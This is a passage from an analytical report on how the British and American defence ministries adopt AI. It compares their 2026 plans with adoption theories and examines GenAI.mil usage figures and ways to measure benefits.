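A monthly "Barrier Removal Board" can waive requirements that do not come from legislation. Lopez reports in *War Department 'SWAT Team' Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development* that Hegseth listed data sharing, testing, contracting and the authority to operate (the security approval for software on a defence network) among the barriers to remove. For example, if departmental policy made a project repeat a security check that another office had completed, the board could waive the repeat.

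If the board recorded which rules projects most often asked it to waive, the department would have something close to the count of common barriers that Dstl recommended, and could change the worst rules for everybody. The memorandum does not require such a record.

The board cannot waive acts of Congress, including the laws that divide the defence budget into separate lines. A successful project can therefore get its approvals quickly and still lack a continuing budget. Hegseth named two immediate sources of extra money, a large spending law from 2025 and a reserve that the department holds back from other budgets. He gave no sums for any project, and neither source amounts to a program of record.

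### What the American projects have shown

The first demonstrations were due by 9 July 2026. Under the memorandum, the monthly results go to senior officials, but nobody has to publish them, so outsiders have only scattered evidence.

The most visible project is GenAI.mil, but Hegseth launched it in December 2025, a month before the memorandum, so the new approach cannot take all the credit for its growth. In late June, *Agentic-AI tool aims to give US commanders new target options ‘within seconds’* (Tucker, 2026) described the kind of tool that Agent Network exists to develop, although it may belong to another programme. Two days later, *Pentagon recruiting new tech talent for AI implementation* (Tucker, 2026) reported on "War Force", a scheme to hire young technologists for two years. The scheme fits Hegseth's orders on talent, but recruitment will take longer to affect adoption.

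All this shows activity, but it does not show whether the seven projects met their deadline. Even a demonstration held on time would have been only a trial in the sense used here.

### The two plans against the 2018 conditions

The table compares the plans with the six conditions set out by Pearson and colleagues. "Covered" means that leaders have ordered or funded the work, not necessarily that anyone has done it.

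| Condition | Britain: letter and investment plan | United States: memorandum |
|---|---|---|
| Research aimed at known problems | Partly covered. £2.1 billion for science and technology, with no AI share given | Mostly omitted, apart from simulation and new tactics |
| Early work on achievable uses | Covered. Knighton oversees four tasks, in sprints of six to nine months | Covered. Seven projects with single leaders and a July deadline |
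| Data that others can use | Covered, but with no owner or date | Covered. The CDAO enforces it, with catalogues due in 30 days |
| More know-how | Covered. One date, for training, and no named owners in the letter | Covered. Hiring and development plans due in 60 days |
| A network of software suppliers | Partly covered. A new procurement model, with no owner or date | Covered. New models within 30 days and open technical interfaces |
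| Governance, and joining software to ships, aircraft and vehicles | Partly covered. The taskforce has an owner, but the wider approach has yet to appear | Partly covered. A waiver board and open interfaces, but no continuing budgets |

The American plan is stronger as a document, mostly because it assigns work to particular officials, but its deadlines do not guarantee results. Hegseth's order for data catalogues repeats one that the department issued in May 2021, probably because not everyone had complied. He added a way to challenge people who refuse to share data. It does not cover records that belong to a contractor, and the gearbox project stalled over records of that kind.

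The British plan covers the existing workforce in more detail, including line managers' objectives, career paths and military education, whereas the American memorandum covers hiring in more detail. The British plan also includes spending figures for four years, though these are only indicative. Adding owners and dates to the letter would take very little work, so the ministry could close much of the gap by publishing the promised strategic approach.

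### Central planning or competition

In a part of the memorandum headed "Competition > Centralized Planning", Hegseth argues that small teams competing on clear measures made the commercial AI industry successful, and that the department should copy this approach. Teams give users tools, collect feedback within days and improve the tools. The CDAO measures how much people use each tool and how it affects their mission, and future funding depends mainly on the results.

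This argument depends on four conditions. It must be hard to predict which uses of AI will prove worthwhile, which seems right when models improve every few months. Trying many ideas must cost much less than backing the wrong one. The measures must distinguish useful tools from merely popular ones. And a team with a better tool must be able to get the data, network access and approvals it needs, because otherwise the team with the best connections will win.

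People who favour planning doubt that last premise. They think most projects face the same few obstacles, which no single team has the resources to remove. They also fear that teams working separately will build incompatible systems and pay several times for the same thing. But planning works only if planners identify the right obstacles and keep their authority long enough to remove them, and both conditions are demanding. The second looks optimistic in Britain, where the minister and the digital chief both changed in 2026.

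An example with invented numbers shows why each side has a point. Suppose that ten teams each have a 20 percent chance of building a useful tool, but no tool can enter service until the ministry releases certain data, which it has a 30 percent chance of doing.

| Situation | Chance that at least one useful tool enters service |
|---|---|
| Ten teams, 30% chance of data release | 27% |
| Twenty teams, 30% chance of data release | 30% |
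| Ten teams, 90% chance of data release | 80% |
| One team, 90% chance of data release | 18% |

Releasing the data achieves little if only one team is trying to use them, and doubling the number of teams without releasing the data achieves almost nothing. The calculation assumes that the teams succeed or fail independently, so competition helps less if they all copy the same idea.

The Pentagon is using contests to choose small drones while it sets up a central command to organise their use. After the second contest, it planned to buy about 60,000 drones from the top performers (Harper, 2026, *Pentagon unveils top performers in latest ‘Gauntlet’ for Drone Dominance Program*). Contests suit this purchase because judges can fly the drones and compare them, but they do not determine who trains the operators or how a battalion should use what it receives, which is where Replicator fell short.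 Less than two weeks after those results, Hegseth announced a new Autonomous Warfare Command to bring drone operations together (Vincent, 2026, *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command*). Two months later, an internal memo set near-term deadlines for establishing it (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*).

The memorandum is a similar mixture, despite its heading. It lets a single office demand anyone's data, which is central planning. The department's new AI chief, Cameron Stanley, also criticised the previous approach as a planner would, calling it "piecemeal", according to GovCon Wire's *War Dept Shifting From AI Strategic Enablement to Delivery Focus, Says CDAO* (2026). Britain starts from planning and adds experimentation. Its leaders want a plan from every area of defence, but also tell staff to be bold and try things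 out.

A middle position is to build independent projects on shared foundations. The defence contractor Thales (2026) calls for a "federated AI ecosystem", with enough coordination to avoid duplication and incompatible standards, and enough freedom for teams to deliver tools where forces need them. Thales would hope to sell parts of such a system, but CSIS proposes a similar division from the buyer's side. It wants the MOD to provide a common vocabulary for describing AI systems, permanent facilities for testing them and better training for the people who buy them, all of which many competing suppliers could use.

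This is probably the best of the three positions, but it does not specify what belongs in the foundations. A reasonable test is whether many projects need something that none of them would pay for alone. Data access, security approval and secure computing easily pass this test. A brigade's planning tool fails it, because the brigade can try several and keep the one that works. Measurement also passes, since a contest needs results that people can compare. Britain still needs to improve its measurement. Thomas (2026), in *UK MoD does not centrally track AI use in policy documents*, found that the ministry leaves individual staff to verify what AI has generated.

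Shared foundations also carry a risk that separate projects do not, because a delay holds up everyone who relies on them. The MOD plans a first version of a secret-level cloud for the whole of defence by the end of 2026. If it is a year late, a team whose tool depends on it will lose that year, however well the tool works, and may reasonably decide to build a small secret-level network of its own.

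## Why armed forces differ in how fast they adopt technology

Armed forces that can buy the same technology often adopt it at very different speeds. By the mid-nineteenth century, every country in Europe had access to railways, rifles and the telegraph, but the Prussian army was the first to work out how to combine them to move its forces quickly. The political scientist Michael Horowitz uses this case in *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power* (2018) to argue that how a force uses an invention matters much more than the invention itself.

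Researchers disagree about what holds the slower armed forces back. Some blame a lack of money and an unwillingness to reorganise, others a weak civilian industry, and others poor data and too few people with good judgement. A ministry that wants to adopt AI faster would spend its money differently depending on who is right.

### Money and reorganisation

Horowitz's adoption-capacity theory, set out in *The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010), holds that every innovation requires both money and reorganisation. The financial cost is usually lower if companies already make the technology for civilian customers. Much more reorganisation is needed when the innovation changes what a force thinks its main job is, or threatens the people with the highest status, such as fighter pilots in an air force. Countries that can afford the innovation and reorganise for it tend to adopt it. The rest look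 for an ally that has it, or for a cheaper way to counter it.

The aircraft carrier is Horowitz's best-known case. The Royal Navy invented it in 1918, but it was the world's best at using battleships. Its admirals saw the carrier mainly as a way to launch aircraft that would spot targets for the battleships' guns. The American and Japanese navies had less invested in battleships and realised that a carrier could be a floating airfield, able to attack by itself. Other countries found carriers very hard to copy. The Soviet Union tried for decades and failed, and most navies preferred to buy submarines and missiles that could sink a carrier. Nuclear weapons were also extremely expensive, but they required much less reorganisation, so a country that could pay for them could usually make use of them.

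Horowitz applied the theory to AI in 2018. He expected Maven, the American software for analysing drone video, to be fairly easy to adopt because it did not threaten any high-status job. He contrasted it with the X-47B, a drone that could take off from and land on an aircraft carrier without a pilot, and blamed bureaucratic resistance for the American military's failure to fund that drone. Before buying a new tool, a ministry can use the same reasoning and ask whose work and standing it would change.

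The theory is hard to test because nobody has a good measure of an organisation's ability to change. Horowitz's book also covers terrorist groups, and it uses a group's age to judge how flexible it is. Critics writing for H-Diplo/ISSF, a forum for scholars of international security, objected that size would be a better measure. Horowitz warns that arguments about a force's culture can become circular, since it is hard to know whether an organisation can adopt something until it has tried. He suggests some signs that are visible beforehand: the organisation spends heavily on research, is young and has a broad idea of its job. The British and American armies are both centuries old, so they do badly on age.

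### The slow spread of electricity

Jeffrey Ding, another political scientist, puts more weight on the civilian economy. According to *Tomorrow's Electricity* (Wellisz, 2024), a review of Ding's book, his central claim is that countries rise to prominence by spreading a general-purpose technology through many industries rather than by dominating a few leading ones. A general-purpose technology, such as electricity or the computer, has uses almost everywhere.

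In *Engines of power*, Ding and Dafoe (2023) extend the argument to armed forces. They start from the premise that general-purpose technologies keep improving, have many different uses, and yield their full benefit only after people adjust the technologies around them. They infer that the military effects will be spread over many small applications, come partly through more productive factories, and take a long time. They also expect the forces backed by the strongest civilian industry to gain the most, because civilian companies do most of the development.

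Ding and Dafoe study the electrification of warfare. Electricity gave armed forces searchlights, telephones, radio and better control of their guns, rather than the rays of destruction that writers in the 1890s expected. Even the leading forces did not use some of these technologies widely until just before the First World War. The US Navy could have started using radio in 1899 but took 15 years to integrate it fully, because senior officers thought it threatened their authority on board. Horowitz's theory explains that delay at least as well as Ding and Dafoe's does.

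The main comparison is between Britain and Russia. The Russian military sponsored electrical research, trained scientists and subsidised companies, and in 1904 it became the first to jam an enemy's radio in combat. But Russia had no leading electrical company of its own and few skilled people outside small pockets such as the navy's mine school. At the Battle of Tannenberg in 1914, one of the two main Russian armies had only 25 telephones and a handful of Morse machines. The Germans learned its marching orders from badly protected messages and took 100,000 Russians prisoner.

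To test whether Russia lagged behind Britain because it was poor or because its officers disliked new technology, Ding and Dafoe looked at submarines, which are not a general-purpose technology. Russia kept much closer to Britain in submarines, which counts against both explanations. However, the navy ran the submarines and the army lost at Tannenberg, so the contrast may partly reflect differences between the two services.

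Ding and Dafoe also disagree with Horowitz about who will benefit from AI. Horowitz thought AI might spread quickly and narrow the gap between strong and weak forces if civilian companies continued to lead its development, though he also described how high computing costs could prevent this. Ding and Dafoe reply that owning a dynamo does not mean an army has adopted electricity. If they are right, a ministry should worry less about obtaining the best model and more about its access to ordinary AI engineers.

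### Cheaper prediction and harder judgement

The economist Avi Goldfarb and the political scientist Jon Lindsay start from the individual decision, which they divide into data, prediction, judgement and action. Their main work on this is *Prediction and Judgment* (2022), and much of its argument appeared earlier in their essay *Artificial Intelligence in War* (2020). Prediction means filling in missing information, and judgement means deciding what matters and how much. *Artificial Intelligence And the Human Context of War*, in The National Interest, gives the example of software that can predict rain, while a person has to decide whether staying dry is worth carrying an umbrella.

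Their economic premise is that when something becomes cheaper, the things people use with it become more valuable, as cheap bread increases the demand for butter. AI makes prediction cheap, so it should increase the value of good data and sound judgement. War tends to be short of both. How much AI helps will therefore depend on the task:

| | Plentiful data | Sparse data |
|---|---|---|
| **Clear goals** | Machines do well, as in logistics and administration | Automation is risky, as when a weapon picks the wrong target |
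| **Difficult judgement** | People and machines work together, as in intelligence and planning | People do better, as in strategy and command |

Goldfarb and Lindsay's historical evidence comes from earlier kinds of automation. Armies once made up for inaccurate weapons with sheer numbers, from volleys of musket fire to the bombing of whole areas. Guided weapons let them use smaller forces, but people still had to find the right targets and coordinate the attacks. As human work shifted to these tasks, headquarters grew larger and their staff better educated.

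American targeting in 2026 shows the same pressure. Steckler cites an official who said Maven could help process fewer than 100 targets a day before computer vision, 1,000 with it, and 5,000 once Anthropic's Claude was part of the system. Suppose a person needs ten minutes (an invented figure) to decide whether a target is lawful and worth striking. Reviewing 100 targets a day would then take about 17 hours, or two to three people working eight-hour shifts. Reviewing 5,000 would take about 833 hours, or more than 100 people. A commander who could not find that many people would have to give each target less thought or leave most of them alone.

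Goldfarb and Lindsay, writing before ChatGPT appeared, argued that people can automate a judgement only when they can specify it precisely in advance. Language models have weakened this part of their case, because an officer can now describe priorities to a model in ordinary words, and the model can apply them to situations that nobody listed beforehand. But someone still has to decide whether the result is any good. The Army War College's *From Reliability to Fit* points out that an operator can in principle check whether software has identified a vehicle correctly and retrain it if not, but that trusting a language model with analysis and planning is a different problem. Staff have no known right plan to compare with the model's.

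### Steckler's eight barriers

Steckler's 2026 study builds on both Horowitz and Ding, but it is more a classification than a theory. It sorts the factors that slow the American military's use of AI into eight overlapping groups, using autonomous drones as the test case.

Steckler's evidence comes from published sources, interviews and years of service as an army aviation officer. The notes list seven interviewees, six of whom spoke to Steckler in October 2025, and the text draws on a few more. They include a former head of the Pentagon's AI centre, a Ukrainian soldier and an executive at a company that builds uncrewed ships. Interviews and first-hand experience are a good way to discover obstacles that official documents leave out. For example, Steckler's unit won an army award partly for persisting with a pairing of helicopters and drones that Steckler now regards as a failure. But a few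 conversations cannot show how common each barrier is, and Steckler does not count how many projects each one stopped.

The study also considers what would happen to the barriers in a total war against an equally powerful enemy:

| Barrier | Example from the study | In a total war |
|---|---|---|
| Technical problems | Drones that navigate by camera struggle in poor visibility | More money and talent, but the hardest problems may remain |
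| Cultural inertia | Ukrainian leaders first dismissed small piloted drones as low-tech | Persists early on, then gives way |
| Bureaucratic processes | Each cost overrun led to new rules | Speeds up |
| Political obstacles | Congress repeatedly stopped the Air Force from retiring an old drone | Among the first to fall |
| Industrial challenges | American drone makers need Chinese batteries and rare earths | Output grows, but missing parts and high labour costs remain |
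| Testing and evaluation | A navy drone helicopter first flew in 2013 and got clearance for operations in 2019 | Speeds up, with a minimum standard of safety |
| Integration into units | A warship captain delayed an AI update in 2024, unsure about using it in combat | Stays difficult, however urgent the need |
| Human oversight | Aircrews in Afghanistan waited up to an hour for permission to fire | Some steps speed up, but commanders still approve the use of force |

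Steckler concludes that such a war would lower most but not all of the barriers, and that by then it might be too late to start. The Second World War gives some support to both points. The United States created a War Production Board with sweeping powers within weeks of Pearl Harbor. It also rushed the B-29 bomber into production before testing was complete, and lost more of the aircraft to engine trouble than to enemy fire.

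Smaller wars seem to speed up adoption much less. In Iraq and Afghanistan, the army and marines took several years to begin serious work on new doctrine for fighting insurgents, and delays in supplying mine-resistant vehicles led to hundreds of deaths.

The Russian case fits Steckler's argument less well, because total war raised one barrier there. War is effective at removing rules and habits, but it can easily make physical shortages worse. Ding and Dafoe describe how the First World War cut Russia off from the foreign transformers and measuring instruments its electrical industry needed, which its own factories could not make even with official help. A war could cut off the United States' supply of Chinese batteries in the same way.

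Armed forces can also remove some rules without a war for national survival. The Pentagon spent 18 months clearing barriers that did not come from legislation, according to an article in War on the Rocks. In the article's view, this was necessary but insufficient, and adoption is likely to stay within a handful of offices unless the department also builds up its policies, workforce and infrastructure. This roughly fits Steckler's list, since removing bureaucracy leaves seven other barriers in place.

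### How far AI resembles electricity

Ding and Dafoe estimate that if AI follows electricity's timetable, starting from the breakthroughs of the early 2010s, its most important military effects might not arrive until around the 2050s. They accept that a single historical case proves little, and that AI differs from electricity in important ways, such as that some AI systems can act on their own.

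That now looks too slow, at least for office work and analysis. CNAS's *GenAI.mil and Three Implications for National Security’s AI Era* (2026) reports that the Pentagon's platform for commercial AI models launched 54 days after the order to launch it. By August 2026 it had 1.7 million active users, or more than 42 percent of what CNAS calls the total defence population. AI could spread faster than electricity because it runs on computers and networks that the department already had, while electricity needed new generators and wiring. Users had also built 100,000 software agents with tools that need little or no programming, so a force may need fewer engineers than Ding and Dafoe supposed.

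Enemies can also make AI malfunction in ways that were not possible with earlier technologies. They could jam a radio or bomb a power station, but they could not make an electric motor turn the wrong way by doing something unexpected. Goldfarb and Lindsay expect opponents to poison the data that an AI system learns from and to adopt tactics that its training never covered.

AI is more like electricity in the organisational changes it requires. Factory owners were reluctant to change their layouts to suit electric motors, and armed forces were slow to take up electrical equipment that required structural changes. A brigade that uses AI to write the same planning documents faster, without changing its planning routine, has made a similar choice. The history of electricity can therefore help a ministry see what it will have to change, though it is a poor guide to how long that will take.

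### Tools made only of software

The rapid growth of GenAI.mil is what Horowitz's theory would predict, and it is consistent with the argument that organisations hold technology back. A chatbot that civilian companies have already built costs little per user, and nobody has to give up a job, a rank or a preferred aircraft to try it.

It is also unclear how much the users rely on the platform. By August they had processed some 11 million documents, an average of between six and seven each, or roughly one a month. That count understates their activity, because many people will have asked questions without uploading anything, but it is not evidence that most have reorganised their work around the platform.

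Steckler argues that software-only tools are simpler to build and scale than drones but still run into technical limits, institutional inertia and integration problems. For instance, they avoid the battery shortage but depend on data centres that take years to build. Using them at the front line is harder still. Daniels (2026), in *AI and autonomy in contested operations*, advises American forces to assume that connections will be poor or nonexistent in most future operations. A model in a distant data centre is no use in those conditions, so somebody has to fit it onto a small computer, power it and carry it. It then faces most of the problems that a drone does.

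### Whether China avoids these obstacles

China's government can give orders to its companies as well as to its armed forces, the People's Liberation Army (PLA). The Cipher Brief's *The AI Race Won't Be Won by the Best Model* cites a 2026 threat assessment that describes a coordinated national strategy to overtake the United States as the most influential AI power by 2030. It also reports that China is quickly deploying autonomous drones and writing swarms into its doctrine. Steckler believes China has invested in the means of spreading technology that the United States and its allies struggle with most.

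Central control probably lowers some of the eight barriers. China has no equivalent of the American congressional committees that keep old aircraft in service. Its industrial problem is also much smaller, since Chinese companies make over 80 percent of the world's commercial drones. By Ding and Dafoe's test, China is far better placed than Russia was in 1914, because the PLA can draw on a large civilian AI industry.

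The other barriers are harder to remove by giving orders. By 2018 the Chinese navy had worked on carrier operations for two decades with firm state support, but Horowitz judged that it was only just starting to become competent. Carrier operations were difficult because thousands of people had to launch and recover aircraft while coordinating with other ships, which they could learn only by practising.

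Data, testing and trust may cause similar problems. The PLA has not fought a major war since 1979, so it has little recent combat data for training models and few officers who have had to decide under fire whether to trust a machine. Goldfarb and Lindsay asked in 2020 whether it had the technical skill, flexibility and experience to make AI work in wartime, which peacetime exercises can only partly test. Ding and Dafoe add that Chinese planners tend to favour "trump card" weapons meant to offset American strengths. If electricity is any guide, AI will benefit them more in communications, intelligence and supply than in such weapons.

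Steckler cites reports that the PLA is training soldiers in "counter-AI warfare", which includes corrupting an enemy's data and exploiting weaknesses in its algorithms. This suggests that Chinese commanders understand how fragile such systems can be, but it does not show that they have made their own sturdier, and outsiders cannot easily find out. Carlos Perez, a security researcher quoted by The Cipher Brief, notes that China runs models it has not made public, so the gap with the United States could be larger or smaller than it appears.

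## What counts as a benefit and how it is measured

An armed force can adopt AI quickly and still gain little from it. A benefit is an improvement in something the ministry would want even if AI did not exist, such as vehicles that are ready to move or money left over for other things. Its size is the difference between what happened with the tool and what would have happened without it. Ministries seldom publish that difference. They publish figures that are easier to collect, which belong to four levels:

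| Level | Question | The gearbox tool |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Can the intended users open the tool? | The workshop has the software |
| Use | How many of them use it, and how often? | Mechanics check its warnings every morning |
| Task performance | Do they do the task faster, more cheaply or better? | The software flags 17 of the 20 gearboxes that later fail |
| Military or financial outcome | Does the force fight better, or the ministry spend less? | More vehicles are fit to drive, or repairs cost less |

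Success at one level does not imply success at the next. Mechanics may have the software and ignore it, or check it every morning and do no better than an experienced sergeant who listens to the engine. If the depot has no spare gearboxes, even an accurate warning puts no extra vehicles on the road. Low user numbers can also mislead, since a planning tool with twelve users may matter more than a chatbot with a million.

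Even full adoption is not a benefit in itself. A headquarters can rebuild its whole routine around a tool that makes its plans worse.

### How many people use GenAI.mil

The Pentagon's GenAI.mil platform is a good test case because officials often quote figures for it. It opened in December 2025 with Google's Gemini, and ChatGPT and Grok were added in August 2026. Lopez, in *ChatGPT, Grok Added to War Department's AI System Options*, reports that Hegseth told all staff in his launch message to start using the platform at once and make it part of their daily work. Log-ins are therefore evidence of compliance with that order as well as of the platform's usefulness.

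In June 2026 Emil Michael, the department's chief technology officer, said that the number of AI users had grown from 80,000 in December to 1.5 million people "using AI every day", according to DefenseScoop's *1.5M people use GenAI.mil, Pentagon CTO says*. The 1.5 million was almost certainly a running total, though some press reports repeated it as a daily figure, including *The Pentagon's AI platform went from 80,000 users to 1.5 million* (Constantin, 2026). Later that month the CDAO (2026) announced that over 1.6 million people "have used" the platform. In September James Mazol, a deputy under secretary, put the total at 1.7 million, of whom about half a million seemed to use generative AI nearly every day, according to *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million ‘power users’* (Harper, 2026).

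The number of prompts is also evidence against a figure of 1.5 million daily users. CDO Magazine's *Pentagon Expands GenAI.mil as AI Adoption Accelerates Across Military Operations* (2026) reports 1.3 million users and more than 57 million prompts by late May. That is about 44 prompts per user since the launch, or about 2.4 million a week across the department. If 1.5 million people had each typed one prompt every working day, the weekly total would have been 7.5 million, about three times the actual average.

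The starting figure of 80,000 users is no more certain. Michael dated it to December 2025, but Mazol dated it to the start of the second Trump administration and said those people were using models the department had developed itself. Use did grow, but the growth spans more than one product.

The share of staff who are users depends on whom officials count as staff. The 1.7 million users are 57 percent of staff if the total is Mazol's figure of three million, 49 percent if it is Michael's three and a half million, and about 42 percent if it is the population CNAS uses.

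Growth also seemed to stall over the summer. *GenAI.mil records almost 1.7M users, plans new model additions* (Kelley, 2026) reported nearly the same total on 2 July as Mazol gave in late September. Two days after Mazol spoke, *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week* (Graham, 2026) reported more users in a single week than Mazol had counted since the platform began. Either Mazol's total was out of date or the two officials were counting different things.

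### A hundred thousand agents

An AI agent carries out several steps on a user's behalf, such as gathering documents and drafting a report from them. Staff built more than 103,000 agents on GenAI.mil in under five weeks in spring 2026, according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon workers vibe-code 100,000 AI ‘agents’ to use on unclassified networks* (2026). Staff were then running about 180,000 sessions a week (a session is one person using one agent once), an average of fewer than two per agent.

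Use varies widely around the average. A popular agent may have thousands of sessions a week, while many others may have had only one, when their builder tried them out. Interest may also have dipped already. The 1.1 million sessions recorded by mid-April average more than 220,000 a week over five weeks, above the 180,000 that the official gave as the current rate.

By June the CDAO was reporting hundreds of thousands of agents, but it gave no figure for sessions. The number of agents mostly shows how easy they are to build. It would be more useful to count the agents that someone other than the builder still uses after three months.

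### A faster draft and a faster report

Officials also make claims about task performance, mostly through anecdotes. Michael said GenAI.mil could draft an annual report to Congress in five hours, compared with the 200 hours of staff time it would otherwise take. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon uses GenAI.mil to create 100K agents* reports that Jacob Glassman, another senior official, told a conference about a short-staffed team that used the platform for a report to Congress and called the result its best in five years. Neither official named the report, and Michael did not say whether the five hours included checking the draft.

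Suppose Michael's figures are right and one person does the drafting. Two hundred hours is 25 working days, and five hours is less than one day. Lawyers, security staff and senior officials then review the report, which takes 30 working days in this invented example.

| Situation | Drafting (days) | Review (days) | Total (days) | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 25 | 30 | 55 | |
| AI drafts, review unchanged | 1 | 30 | 31 | 44% |
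| AI drafts, reviewers need an extra week | 1 | 35 | 36 | 35% |
| AI drafts, review cut to 20 days | 1 | 20 | 21 | 62% |

Drafting hours fall by more than 97 percent, but total time falls by only 44 percent. Even an instant draft would bring the total reduction to just 45 percent, so a better model would hardly help, and any further reduction has to come from the review.

Thirty days is a plausible guess. GAO found that in 2024 the DoD took an average of 54 days to check GAO's draft reports for sensitive information and 74 days for full security reviews, against a deadline of 30 days. These were GAO's reports rather than the department's, but the figures give an idea of how long clearance can take.

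Before anyone starts drafting, the office that handles the department's relations with Congress has to identify which reports Congress has asked for. This can take three to six months, according to GAO's *Defense Management* (2022). Adding three months, or 65 working days, to the example brings the total to 120 days before AI and 96 after it, a reduction of 20 percent.

The hours saved may be worth having even if Congress waits almost as long for its reports. According to GAO, there were 1,429 new reporting requirements in the 2020 financial year, up from 513 in 2000. If each took 200 hours and AI saved 195 of them, the department would save about 279,000 hours a year, the full-time work of roughly 160 people in a department of three million. The department would benefit only if it then saved money by employing fewer people or had more useful work for those 160 to do.

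### Evidence from civilian software

The best civilian evidence on this problem comes from *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026), which covers more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. It compares each developer who took up an AI tool with a similarly active one from the same week a year earlier. The comparison group comes from the earlier year because many people who appear not to use AI today use it privately.

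Developers who adopted all three generations of AI coding tools, from autocomplete to agents that work alone, made 180 percent more commits (the small sets of changes programmers record as they work). But they worked on only 50 percent more projects and put out only 30 percent more finished releases. In four app marketplaces, the number of new apps rose, but people's total use of new apps in their first three months did not.

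Demirer and colleagues explain the pattern with the weak-link reasoning of Kremer's O-ring model. People still have to review the code, merge it and prepare the release. They estimate the elasticity of substitution between AI's output and this human effort at 0.25, where zero would mean that extra code cannot make up for missing reviewers at all.

The study has limits as a guide to defence. It was not a randomised experiment, although the researchers ran the same test on coding tools without AI as a check. It also leaves out software that organisations write for their own use, which is much of what a ministry would produce. A ministry can order its staff to use a new program, so it depends less on finding customers, but it probably needs more approvals than an app developer.

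In *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?*, Eastwood reports that Demirer advises managers to move resources to the later stages. In the report example, this means having some of the people who used to draft help with the review.

### What the ministries cannot see

The DoD's count of 378 AI "use cases" in February 2026 is a poor guide to benefits. GAO defines a use case as a specific scenario where the department employs AI, so Maven and a tool with ten users would each count once. The total also doesn't show what each use costs or whether it works. Two months later staff had built over 103,000 agents, so the list misses much small-scale activity.

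Britain has a similar gap in its data. In November 2026 a Freedom of Information request revealed that the MOD does not centrally track the use of AI in policy documents, as Thomas reported. So the ministry cannot tell how many of its policies AI helped to write, let alone whether those policies contain more mistakes than others. Checking a random sample of documents each year would be enough to find out. Recording every use would be tiresome, and staff might stop admitting to it.

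In a January memorandum, Hegseth told the department to measure how new AI affects its missions. In April, Glassman expected that there would not necessarily be "cold, hard metrics" for all the efficiency gains, and compared the task to measuring what the department gained by replacing typewriters with computers. Glassman has a point about the department as a whole. As Demirer and colleagues recall, the economist Robert Solow noticed in 1987 that heavy spending on computers was hardly showing up in productivity statistics. But the department can still measure how long a report takes to produce, even if gains across the whole department are hard to measure.

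Nobody appears to have published an independent evaluation of what GenAI.mil has achieved. The DoD Office of Inspector General limited an earlier review of the CDAO to its strategy and policy, and said it would consider reviewing AI products later. *Generative AI Adoption in the US Military*, from the Mack Institute at the University of Pennsylvania's business school, estimates that productivity could rise by up to 17 percent and argues that the department needs a framework for independent assessment.

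### A usable benefits plan

A ministry can avoid most of these problems by writing a short plan before it introduces a tool. The plan needs to include a baseline, a comparison group, a named owner, the system's lifetime cost and a stopping rule.

The baseline records how long the work takes and how many mistakes people make before they start using the tool. GAO recommended in 2022 that the department collect more performance data on its reports to Congress, and those data would have made Michael's claim much easier to check.

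In the U.S. Army's *Army launches Army Enterprise LLM Workspace*, an article that the AI platform wrote about itself, an official credits the platform with updating 300,000 personnel descriptions in a week. Updating each by hand takes about ten minutes, which implies a saving of about 50,000 hours, but that figure is of little use without an error rate. Checking 300 descriptions at random, at ten minutes each, would take 50 hours. If 5 percent of them were wrong, the Army would know the true rate to within about two and a half percentage points.

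A comparison group is necessary because other things change while a tool is being introduced. In spring 2026, for example, the Pentagon had lost staff to a resignation scheme, and the war with Iran gave the remaining staff more work. Suppose a ministry has 40 offices that write reports and picks 20 at random to receive a drafting tool first. Their average time per report falls from 55 days to 36, but in the other 20 offices it also falls, from 55 to 50, because a new manager has simplified the forms. The tool therefore accounts for 14 of the 19 days saved.

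The department gave up the simplest version of this test when it opened GenAI.mil to everybody at once, but it could still run others. Michael said that 50,000 people had signed up for training and that there was a waiting list, so the department could assign places by lottery and compare the people who got one with those still waiting. It could do the same with help from the GenAI.mil Task Force. According to Collins (2026), in *All About GenAI.mil Task Force, the Team Accelerating Pentagon’s AI Transformation*, this team is helping units such as the 82nd Airborne Division change how they work.

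The official who runs the work should be responsible for the benefit, rather than the office that runs the AI tool, which has an incentive to measure success by the number of users. If the tool helps staff draft reports, for example, the official who has to deliver them cares whether they arrive on time, and can move the drafters to other jobs if the tool saves them hours.

Costs over the system's life include the licence, computing, training, checking, new security approvals and eventual replacement. Officials across the American government found AI costs hard to understand, according to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026). Each query uses computing power, so costs grow with use and a rising number of users is partly an expense. At the conference Harper covered, Cameron Stanley, who heads the CDAO, said the department needs to match the size of its models to their tasks to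 reduce this cost.

A stopping rule states in advance what result would end the project. For the drafting tool, it might be a saving of less than five days over the comparison group after six months, or twice as many errors. Without such a rule, a sponsor can nearly always justify continuing by pointing to some figure that has improved. But the rule has to allow for a tool that never got the data or trained users it needed, because the right response may be to supply them.

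### Measuring military advantage in peacetime

Many officers would object that winning is the most important benefit, and that nobody can measure it until there is a war. They are partly right, because enemies adapt, major wars are rare, and no exercise can show whether a weapon has deterred an attack.

However, the objection does not apply to most of what ministries use AI for today. Reports, repairs and spare parts have the same costs in peace as in war. *Britain unveils details on AI defense programs* (Chuter, 2023) describes two British projects, one on helicopter maintenance and the other in a beach-landing exercise. For the maintenance project, the ministry can count how many helicopters are fit to fly in peacetime.

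Benefits are harder to measure for beach landings, but an exercise can still produce evidence if planners design it to do so. One headquarters staff plans with the AI tool and another without it, against opponents who are free to jam, hide and deceive. Umpires then judge the plans without knowing which staff had the tool. The British Army's 2021 planning trial could have provided evidence without a war, but it lacked published figures.

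The main weakness of exercises is that there are few of them. Suppose a brigade fights six pairs of mock battles and does better with the tool in five. If the tool made no difference, luck would produce a result at least that good about 11 percent of the time. Simulations can supply many more battles, though their results depend on what the designers assumed about the enemy.

Benefits are hard to measure in wartime too. Units in combat rarely have a comparison group, and the usual wartime figures, such as the number of targets Maven helps to process or the share of drones that hit, measure how well a task is done, not whether the campaign is going better. For a tool whose value would appear only in a major war, a ministry may have to rely on judgement, as it does when it buys a submarine. It can at least write down that judgement beforehand, along with the exercise result that would change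 it.

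## Data, computing and networks

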